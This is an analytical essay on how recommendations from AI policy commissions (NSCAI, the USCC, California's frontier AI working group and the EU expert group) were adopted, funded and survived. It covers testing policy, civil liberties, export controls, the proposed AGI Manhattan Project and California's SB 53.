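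The commissioners wanted "an entirely new type" of testing for AI because the usual methods could not show that a system would behave as intended. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* asked the Pentagon to test systems continuously, provide better tools and test ranges, and change how it sets requirements. It also called for a full-time, senior official for responsible AI in every national security agency and armed service, and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to supply standards and measures that others could use.

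This advice served competition as well as safety. The commissioners warned that if AI systems often failed, officers would not use them and Congress would not pay for them, so even an official who cared only about deploying AI quickly could support better testing.

The Pentagon adopted much of the commission's safety advice. In June 2022 it published a plan for responsible AI that covered testing. In January 2023 it revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revision is weak evidence of the commission's influence, since the commissioners had judged the existing procedures adequate. NIST published a framework for managing AI risks the same month, but Congress had ordered the framework before the commission's final report came out.

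The advice did reach testing specialists. The summary of *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, quoted the commission's call for new methods. By 2024 the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing had a software and AI adviser. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) lists that adviser among its sponsors. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

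Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth's order did not repeal the testing policies that the office applies.

### Privacy and civil liberties

On surveillance and policing, the commissioners recommended procedures instead of prohibitions. They wrote in NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* that they would not try to "draw all of the lines" on what agencies might do. According to Wiley Rein's *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), they wanted Congress to require risk reports and impact assessments for certain new AI systems involving Americans and for significant updates to those systems. They also proposed reviews before deployment, ways for people to challenge decisions, and a stronger Privacy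 and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors counterterrorism programmes. A task force would study what further rules were needed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* also describes a proposal for independent centres to test national security systems that could affect Americans.

EPIC, which had sued the commission over its closed meetings, welcomed these safeguards. But in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021), EPIC also complained that the commissioners had not proposed substantive limits for Congress to enact, even though it had urged them to do so the year before. EPIC warned that without binding limits now, the technology would outpace attempts to regulate it.

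None of the fourteen AI-related provisions that Stanford HAI found in the fiscal 2022 NDAA concerned civil liberties. A year later, Congress included the Advancing American AI Act in the fiscal 2023 NDAA. The act required the White House budget office to consider NSCAI's recommended practices for responsible AI when writing guidance for federal agencies, and it required agencies to list their uses of AI. This is the best evidence that the commission influenced civil liberties policy, because its work is mentioned by name in the law.

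President Biden went further by executive action. In March 2024, new guidance required civilian agencies to assess the impact of AI systems that affected people's rights or safety, and a memorandum that October set similar duties for national security agencies. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's main AI order and told officials to review everything done under it, which put the memorandum in doubt. The budget office's new guidance that April kept impact assessments, testing before use and a right of appeal for "high-impact" systems, but it exempted national security systems, which were the commission's main concern.

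The institutions the commissioners wanted to strengthen fared worse. In January 2025 Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, which the commission had wanted to give a larger role.

### The two kinds of advice compared

The table covers seven safety recommendations and the ten competition proposals whose early results are described above. The safety recommendations come from the four main subjects in the final report, with separate rows where different bodies had to act. The table omits proposals with no clear public record of what happened to them, such as research on verifying arms control.

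In the adoption column, "yes" means that official policy came to include the main substance of the proposal by the end of 2026, and "partly" means that it came to include a narrower version. The funding column covers money for the measure itself. The last column shows whether the measure remained in force after Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. All three columns involve judgment, and none measures influence.

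| Recommendation | Adoption | Funding | Survival under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| US statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Yes, 2022 | None needed | Yes, with a similar principle in law |
| Matching pledges from Russia and China | Partly, China in 2024 | None needed | Yes, according to Bessent |
| Talks with both on AI and crises | Partly, China in 2024 | Little needed | Lapsed, then resumed with China |
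| New testing policy and capacity at the Pentagon | Yes, 2022–2024 | Some | Weakened by staff cuts |
| Testing standards from NIST | Yes, 2023 | Some | Yes |
| Risk and impact assessments | Partly, 2024 | Mostly existing budgets | Partly, with national security systems in doubt |
| A stronger civil liberties board | No | None | Existing board lost its quorum |
| **Competition** | | | |
| Subsidies for chip factories | Yes, 2022 | $39 billion | Yes, on changed terms |
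| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Yes, 2022–2023 | Mostly existing budgets | Yes |
| National AI research infrastructure | Partly, 2024 | Pilot only | Yes, as a pilot |
| National Technology Foundation | Partly, 2022 | Far below the request | Smaller version still in law |
| US Digital Service Academy | Partly, 2022 | Scholarships only | Smaller version still in law |
| Five others, including yearly doubling of research funding and easier immigration | No | None as proposed | Not applicable |

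The government fully adopted three of the commission's seven safety recommendations and two of its ten competition proposals. Without the two testing recommendations, which also helped the military use AI, the adoption rate for safety falls to one in five, the same as for competition.

Competition measures received far more funding than safety measures, but chip subsidies account for most of the gap. Of the six safety measures that the government adopted at least partly, three lapsed or were weakened after the change of president. All five competition measures stayed in place in some form, though someone applying a stricter standard might count the new terms for chip subsidies as a partial reversal.

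### Why the results differ

Cost helps explain why recommendations were adopted, but not whether they lasted. Adding a sentence to a policy review costs almost nothing, so the Pentagon could accept it without taking money from anything else. Most of the other safety proposals were also cheap compared with chip factories. But a cheap measure creates few jobs or contracts, so fewer people lose anything when a later government drops it.

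Trump also attacked the chip subsidies and asked Congress in March 2025 to repeal the CHIPS Act. Congress did not, and companies were already building subsidized factories in several states. The testing office and the civil liberties board had no comparable industry support. Their natural defenders were groups such as EPIC, which had found the commission's proposals too weak.

Some safety proposals also needed another country's cooperation. The United States could not force Russia to make commitments, and the invasion of Ukraine ended the talks where Washington might have sought them. The export controls depended on other governments too, but the Netherlands and Japan were allies, and Washington could pressure their companies.

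When a recommendation is vague, an agency can more easily claim to have adopted it, and it is harder to judge whether the agency carried it out. For example, an agency can satisfy a call to improve its testing policy with almost any new document. The nuclear recommendation was unusually precise and even specified the document in which the statement should appear. The request for "meaningful dialogue" with China was much looser, so a single day of talks in Geneva could count as partial success.

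### How far one commission can settle the question

Groups of seven and ten recommendations are too small to show that safety advice generally fares worse. Coding one or two recommendations differently would change the ranking on adoption or narrow the gap on survival. The results are still evidence against the simpler claim that governments take a commission's advice on competitiveness and ignore the rest.

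The commission also gave its safety recommendations less help than its recommendations on competing with China. After publishing its final report, it concentrated on NDAA proposals for keeping the United States ahead of China, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The chapter on autonomous and nuclear weapons also had no separate "Blueprint for Action", although the commissioners said the subject was important enough to set out in full in the chapter itself. Some of the difference in how the two kinds of advice fared may therefore come from how hard the commissioners pushed, not from how governments treat safety.

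The evidence on which measures survived is also weak because it comes from a single change of president. Biden had put most of the civil liberties measures into orders and memoranda, which a successor can revoke without Congress, while Congress had written the chip subsidies into law. The law also requires agencies to list their uses of AI, and Trump's budget office kept that requirement. A measure's legal form may therefore have mattered more than whether it concerned safety or competition.

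## The call for a Manhattan Project for AGI and what followed

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. This was the commission's top recommendation that year, and the commissioners compared the programme to the Manhattan Project. Congress did not create the programme, but a year later President Donald Trump launched a national AI effort and made the same comparison.

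The USCC is permanent and reports every year, unlike the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI). If Congress ignores a proposal, the commissioners can repeat, revise or drop it in later reports, so those reports show how committed they were to it.

### What the commissioners asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and proposed two specific steps.

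Under the proposal, Congress would authorize and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Agencies mostly depend on yearly appropriations, so a company planning a large data centre can't normally count on federal money several years ahead.

The secretary of defense would also give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the government's highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. A maker of electrical transformers with orders from the AGI project and a hospital would have to fill the AGI project's order first.

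The commissioners did not say how much the project would cost, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out. They also did not name an agency to run it. NSCAI had attached draft laws and a funding table to its proposals, whereas a congressional aide who supported the AGI project would have had to design most of it.

The project's goal was unclear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that it would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match an average person in every field years before it beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best surgeon at surgery, so Congress would not have known when the project had succeeded.

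### How strong the evidence was

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, especially when those technologies reward whoever develops them first. To justify a crash programme, the commission also had to show that AGI was such a technology, that China might develop it first, and that American companies would be too slow without the government.

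The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had held a hearing on technology in February 2024. The agenda in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) lists a panel called "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum". A witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed Chinese AI investment, the main institutions and the government's rules for AI.

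Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, reasoned that because China has four times as many people as the United States, equal technology would give it an economy four times as large. "Parity means the West is losing," he said, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group. On this view, a shrinking American lead is already an emergency. But equal technology would not by itself make the average Chinese worker as productive as the average American, because productivity also depends on other things.

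The commissioners judged the United States and China to be "neck and neck" across technologies overall, but they put the United States ahead in AI models, The Decoder reported. Their most drastic proposal therefore concerned a field in which they thought their own country led.

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the report on the day it came out. Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending the American project and none giving evidence of a Chinese one. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aimed for world leadership by 2030, but Lovely thought its targets resembled those of an ordinary industrial policy. Lovely also found basic mistakes, such as references to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model".

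The mistakes are embarrassing but don't affect the argument much. A public plan from 2017 is also poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely's main point is much stronger, because a commission that studies only China should have been able to support its most important claim about the country.

Later evidence has mostly supported Lovely. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool rather than to reach AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). A month earlier, Luong (2026) reached a similar view in *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper, writing that China was trying to win through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than through one breakthrough model. Luong left open whether China preferred this approach or had been forced into it by a shortage of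 chips.

Helberg was partly right, since the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has said that AGI is its goal. But a company's ambition is different from a national programme, which is what the commissioners were recommending in response.

### The commissioners' defence

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, defended it in an Axios interview in early 2025. Kuiken was not among the seven commissioners that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed at the February 2024 hearing, so the proposal may owe little to the testimony there.

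Kuiken had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. His argument therefore did not depend on proof that China was racing. In January 2025, two months after the report, DeepSeek surprised many people in Washington by releasing a model called R1 that came close to the best American ones.

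This is a reasonable argument for watching China closely and keeping some capacity in reserve, but a weaker one for a crash programme, because no evidence could count against it. If American spies find no Chinese project, it may just be well hidden. Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States, and then both countries would race because each assumed the other was already racing. Lovely compared the situation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though later intelligence showed that it had four.

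Axios also asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" that people would have to confront. He addressed who should own the technology, but if nobody could control it, the owner's nationality would matter much less. Asked whether a race called for more regulation, Schriver said that the lack of it did not concern him at that point and that he would worry more if the country were complacent while China surged ahead.

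Kuiken pointed out that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. But in the 1940s the government owned the main plants and the bombs they produced. The commissioners did not say who would own an AGI that a company built under a federal contract.

### What Congress did with it

Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up. Nearly two years later, no bill to create the programme appears to have passed either chamber. The closest Congress came was the Pentagon steering committee on AGI in the defence policy act for fiscal 2026. The committee's task is a study, which is much less than a crash programme, and by then lawmakers had many reasons to want a study besides the call for a Manhattan Project.

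The proposal lacked a price, an agency and a draft bill, but a bigger obstacle was probably that companies were already doing the work. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2025, according to an estimate that Luong cites. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money, so the four companies spent the equivalent of more than ten Manhattan Projects that year on their own initiative. The government had to pay for the atomic bomb because no company would have built one on its own in 1942. Congress could reasonably wonder what public money would add to the development of AGI.

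Jordan Tama's theory that commissions can break a deadlock by providing a focal point supports the same conclusion. Few members of Congress were demanding a government AGI project, so there was no deadlock to break.

Other recommendations in the same report did better. The second was to end a customs exemption that let online purchases worth less than $800 enter the country duty-free. In July 2025 Congress voted to abolish the exemption from 2027, and Trump suspended it before then. The commission also recommended tighter limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and Congress wrote such limits into the defence policy act for fiscal 2026. But both ideas had strong supporters before the commission reported. In September 2024, for example, the Biden administration had announced its own plan to restrict the customs exemption.

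Nobody seems to have published a count of how many recommendations from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) Congress has adopted. The commission's website lets readers sort the recommendations by topic, type and date, but not by outcome. The commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) says, without giving a number, that Congress used a 2018 law to adopt "many" of the 2017 proposals on foreign investment. The commission made 32 recommendations in 2024, 28 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Some have half a dozen parts, so any total would depend heavily on what counted as one recommendation. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's yearly grades were generous, but outsiders could check them.

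### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. He called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order could look like a delayed success for the commission's report.

Trump's order describes a different project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models on a single platform. Researchers would use it to train models for science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. The following month it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

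Like the commission's proposal, the order makes a historical comparison, gives AI companies a role and describes the country as being in a race. But AGI is not among the mission's goals. The order also contains no DX rating or new multi-year contracting power, and it makes the work depend on money that Congress has appropriated.

The comparison has more obvious sources than the USCC. The Department of Energy's laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, as Trump noted in the order. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been calling AI a second Manhattan Project since early 2025. In July 2024, four months before the commission reported, the Washington Post reported that Trump's allies had drafted an order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military AI. The same month, the Biden administration's Department of Energy presented a plan to use the laboratories' data and computers to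 build AI for science and security. In 2020, the House Future of Defense Task Force had already used the Manhattan Project as its model for AI.

No public document appears to connect the order to the commission. One possible channel was Helberg, who joined the administration as a senior State Department official the month before Trump signed the order. But the State Department did not run the programme, and Helberg's presence shows only that someone in the government knew the proposal well. The Genesis Mission is therefore poor evidence of the commission's influence. It is also not a clear case of adoption, because the government adopted the commission's metaphor but not its goal.

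### Eric Schmidt's case against the project

The proposal did give opponents a specific plan to argue against. In March 2025, less than four months after the commission reported, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and the Pentagon. Schmidt had chaired NSCAI and had spent years urging the government to beat China in AI.

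They objected mainly that other countries would try to stop such a project. If the United States tried to make itself safer by gathering its best researchers and chips in one enormous secure facility, China could see the site from space and work out its purpose. If Chinese leaders believed that success would leave them permanently at America's mercy, or that Americans might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. The project could start a war if they tried to steal the model, sabotage its training through a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre.

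Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this threat could also keep the peace, because each country would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance and so would not attempt one. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. They still wanted the United States to compete, by making more chips at home and using AI in its armed forces, and to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists.

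The theory has problems of its own. The destruction of a city is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance, so one country could attack over a project that the other considered normal. Companies can also make sabotage harder by spreading training across several sites. The objection to the commission's plan still holds even if the proposed standoff would not work. If anything, it is stronger, since rivals who can't rely on a stable balance have more reason to panic.

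The commissioners seem to have assumed that China's only possible response to an American crash programme would be to run faster or lose.

### What replaced the AGI project

The commissioners did not repeat the proposal in the public text of their 2025 recommendations. They could have included it in the eighth recommendation, on "advanced technology competition" with China, which is classified. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which summarizes the 2026 report's main proposals on AI, chips and data, does not mention it either.

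The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists Schriver as the commission's chair and Kuiken as its vice chair. Both men had defended the project in public, so a change of leadership can't explain why the commission dropped it. In August 2026 Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news report.

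The table compares the main proposals on AI and related technologies across the three years.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Crash programme | None in public | None in Radio Free Asia's summary |
| Chip exports | More staff and better data to enforce controls | Tracking of chips; China may rent the best ones but not buy them | Exporters must prove that sales to China do not displace US supply |
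| Chinese AI products | Restrict or ban advanced humanoid robots | Security standards for Chinese robots in critical infrastructure | Independent security assessment of open-weight models in sensitive uses |
| Other national efforts | Federal investment in quantum technology and biotechnology | "Quantum First" by 2030; a task force on autonomous systems | An "American Data Initiative" |

In its 2025 proposal on quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission repeated the reasoning behind the AGI project. It wrote that it "presumes" that China is racing to build such a machine and probably hiding its best work, and warned that coming second could have irreversible consequences. Kuiken had made almost the same argument about AGI, but it is more persuasive here because breaking a particular kind of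 encryption is a definite goal, and the commissioners could ask for a definite defence, encryption that quantum computers can't break.

The emphasis on data in 2026 fits the theory in Luong's staff paper. Luong describes two loops. In the first, Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and other developers improve them. In the second, factories and robots that use these models produce data for training better ones. Export controls on advanced chips slow the training of the largest models but do little to stop companies from training small ones on factory data, so Luong suggests the controls may target the wrong part of the competition. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission repeated in June 2026 that the two countries have "fundamentally different theories" of how to lead in AI. If adoption matters as much as Luong thinks, an American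 sprint to AGI would have been a poor response to what China was doing. But the paper came out four months after the 2025 report, so it cannot be why the commissioners first dropped the project.

The commissioners continued to focus on chips. According to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026), they said in their 2026 report that China still had far less computing power, "largely due to U.S. export controls". They also found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued rules on this practice the same week. The rules were very unlikely to be a response to a report that had just come out, but the commissioners had already asked in 2025 for checks on Chinese customers who rent computing power.

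The proposal on displaced supply would require companies that want to sell advanced AI chips to China to show that the sale does not use up manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs. The test would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, all of which are in short supply and needed for high-end AI chips. In October 2025 the Senate had passed a measure to give American buyers priority for such chips, but negotiators left it out of the final defence policy act. Because senators had already voted for a similar measure, the commissioners had a much better chance of providing a focal point than they did with AGI.

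### Safety as protection against China

The commissioners paid little attention in any of the three years to harm that AI might cause by itself. The clearest exception is in the 2025 recommendation on autonomous systems, including humanoid robots and drones, where they asked the State Department to lead "allied coordination on autonomous weapons arms control". But in the same item they called for countering Chinese robot exports, and they wanted the Pentagon to deploy autonomous systems quickly, including in combat. They also asked for retraining for workers displaced by automation.

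In 2026 they proposed something closer to a conventional safety measure. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization before anyone could use them in designated areas such as critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. Developers would also have to disclose more about where a model came from. The stated concerns were data protection and cybersecurity. These have some basis, since Luong cites a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

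Two days after the commission reported, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on the same subject. The chairmen compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which a House committee had called a threat in 2012 and which Congress later had to spend billions of dollars removing. They warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ in behaviour and security. Their investigation must have been almost finished when the commission reported, so the overlap suggests a shared worry more than influence. Still, committee chairmen already want to act on the problem the commission's proposal addresses, which was never true of the AGI project.

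The commissioners proposed independent testing of Chinese AI systems before their use in sensitive settings. Many safety researchers want much the same for all powerful AI systems. Under the proposal, a power company that installed an American model with the same security flaw as a Chinese one would not need an assessment.

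## Commissions asked about risk and ethics in California, the EU and the UN

NSCAI and the USCC both had to treat AI as part of a contest with other countries. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the European Commission and UN Secretary-General António Guterres instead asked panels of experts how to govern the technology, and official action followed each panel's advice. California enacted an AI law less than four months after its working group reported. The EU passed one five years after its expert group published ethics guidelines, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel within a year of the UN advisory body's final report.

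### The veto behind California's working group

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the most powerful AI models, those that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, developers would have had to write safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have created a state board to oversee developers.

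Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and thought a California law might be justified if Congress did not act. He said any such law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

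The same day, Newsom announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he also promised to keep working with the legislature the following year. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity but said he looked forward to engaging with the working group. Both men wanted a law but disagreed about its form, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature. Tama expects a commission's proposal to become a focal point in this kind of deadlock.

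Li had publicly argued against SB 1047 before the veto, so it was hard for the industry to dismiss her as hostile. Her co-leads were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The three published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued the final report on 17 June.

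### What the working group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and takes no position on any bill. Under the approach it calls "trust but verify", developers should disclose what they know about their own models, because they know the most about them, and outsiders should be able to check those disclosures.

Newsom had demanded empirical evidence, but no AI system had yet caused a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues kept this from becoming a reason to wait by counting simulations, safety tests and the history of other industries as evidence. They pointed out that people can predict the harm a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They described how tobacco and oil companies had kept research on the dangers of their products from the public, though they did not accuse AI companies of the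 same motives. They also cited developers' own warnings, such as OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

The group wanted developers to publish more about their training data, their safety and security practices, their tests before release, and how people use their models. In a 2024 index, the main developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks. The group also wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models, because companies' terms of service often let them ban such researchers. It suggested protecting employees who report a danger even when their company has broken no law.

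Incident reporting would work much as it does in aviation and medicine. Developers would have to report certain harms to the government, users could report them voluntarily, and agencies would look for patterns. The group advised starting with a short list of harms so that agencies would not miss serious reports among trivial ones.

Every rule of this kind needs a threshold that determines which companies it covers. The group thought thresholds based on a model's tested risks or its effects on the public were promising, but admitted both were hard to measure. Computing power is easier to measure, so it could serve as a first filter.

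### SB 53 before and after the report

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, as Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the April version would only protect whistleblowers at companies with very expensive models and start planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 in May.

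On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended his bill to require published safety plans, transparency reports for new models, and incident reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for these changes. The table compares the group's main advice with the law Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

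| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks, safeguards and the reasoning behind safety decisions | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Close |
| Tests before release | Publish results, and explain how much access and independence outside testers had | Large developers must summarize results and the extent of outside testers' involvement | Partial |
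| Independent researchers | Protect them from bans and legal threats | Nothing | None |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangerous but legal conduct, and consider covering contractors | Protects such reports, but only from employees who handle safety risks | Partial |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, with a short initial list of harms | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk; the public may report | Close |
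| Thresholds | Avoid relying on computing power alone or on general measures of company size; allow for updates | 10^26 calculations, plus yearly revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties; yearly review | Partial |
| Training data and actual use | Disclose more about both | Nothing on either, though a 2024 state law already covers training data | None |

Most of the law's contents had already appeared in Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, including safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The working group treated public computing, and so CalCompute, as outside its task. The report's main effect was probably to show Wiener which of his earlier ideas Newsom would accept. Wiener may have intended to add them anyway, but the report would still have affected when he did.

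The law's wording is stronger evidence of influence. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), names the working group and repeats several of the group's principles almost word for word. Officials who review the threshold each year must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed the same three considerations in the same order.

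SB 53's thresholds fit less well with the report and with Newsom's veto. The group had warned against using general measures of company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. Yet under SB 53, developers have heavier duties if their revenue is high enough. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. Neither bill would cover a small model with dangerous capabilities in biology.

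SB 53 puts a much lighter burden on companies than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, a cap of at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and does not make developers liable for releasing a harmful model. This difference explains Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 better than the objections in his SB 1047 veto message do.

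### What lawmakers cut

Lawmakers left third-party evaluations out of one of the principles they copied into SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency".

In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, and presented them as a way to carry out the group's advice. This interpreted the advice loosely, since the group had praised third-party auditing in general but focused on independent researchers. By September the bill no longer included the audits, and the committee listed their removal among thirteen changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

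Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The attorney general lost the power to update the threshold, and a state department will make recommendations to the legislature instead. Developers no longer have to report the theft of a model unless it results in death or injury. The group had noted that reporting systems in other industries also collect near misses.

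The whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else must rely on an older law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told legislators that the last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties. He said the amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's advice, according to a CalMatters transcript. His description fits the new requirement that smaller developers publish basic facts about their models, but not the removal of the audits.

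The San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that lawmakers weakened several provisions. But at least one change made the law stricter. A risk now counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in the July version.

Support also became less unanimous. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

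### SB 53 since it took effect

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and there is little public evidence yet of what it has achieved. The state's yearly summaries of incidents begin in 2027, and CalCompute depends on a separate funding decision. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The law gives developers some reason to promise little in their frameworks, because a vaguer framework is harder to violate.

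Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. When the working group reported, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on them, as Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* noted. Two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add a ban to the yearly defence policy act.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The only state law he criticized by name was Colorado's. An executive order can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules.

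By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule.

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The working group may therefore have had some indirect influence on New York, although the legislature there had passed its bill before the group's report came out.

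### From the EU's seven requirements to the AI Act

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose members had fought over red lines, published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, none legally binding. That July Ursula von der Leyen, then nominee for European Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office.

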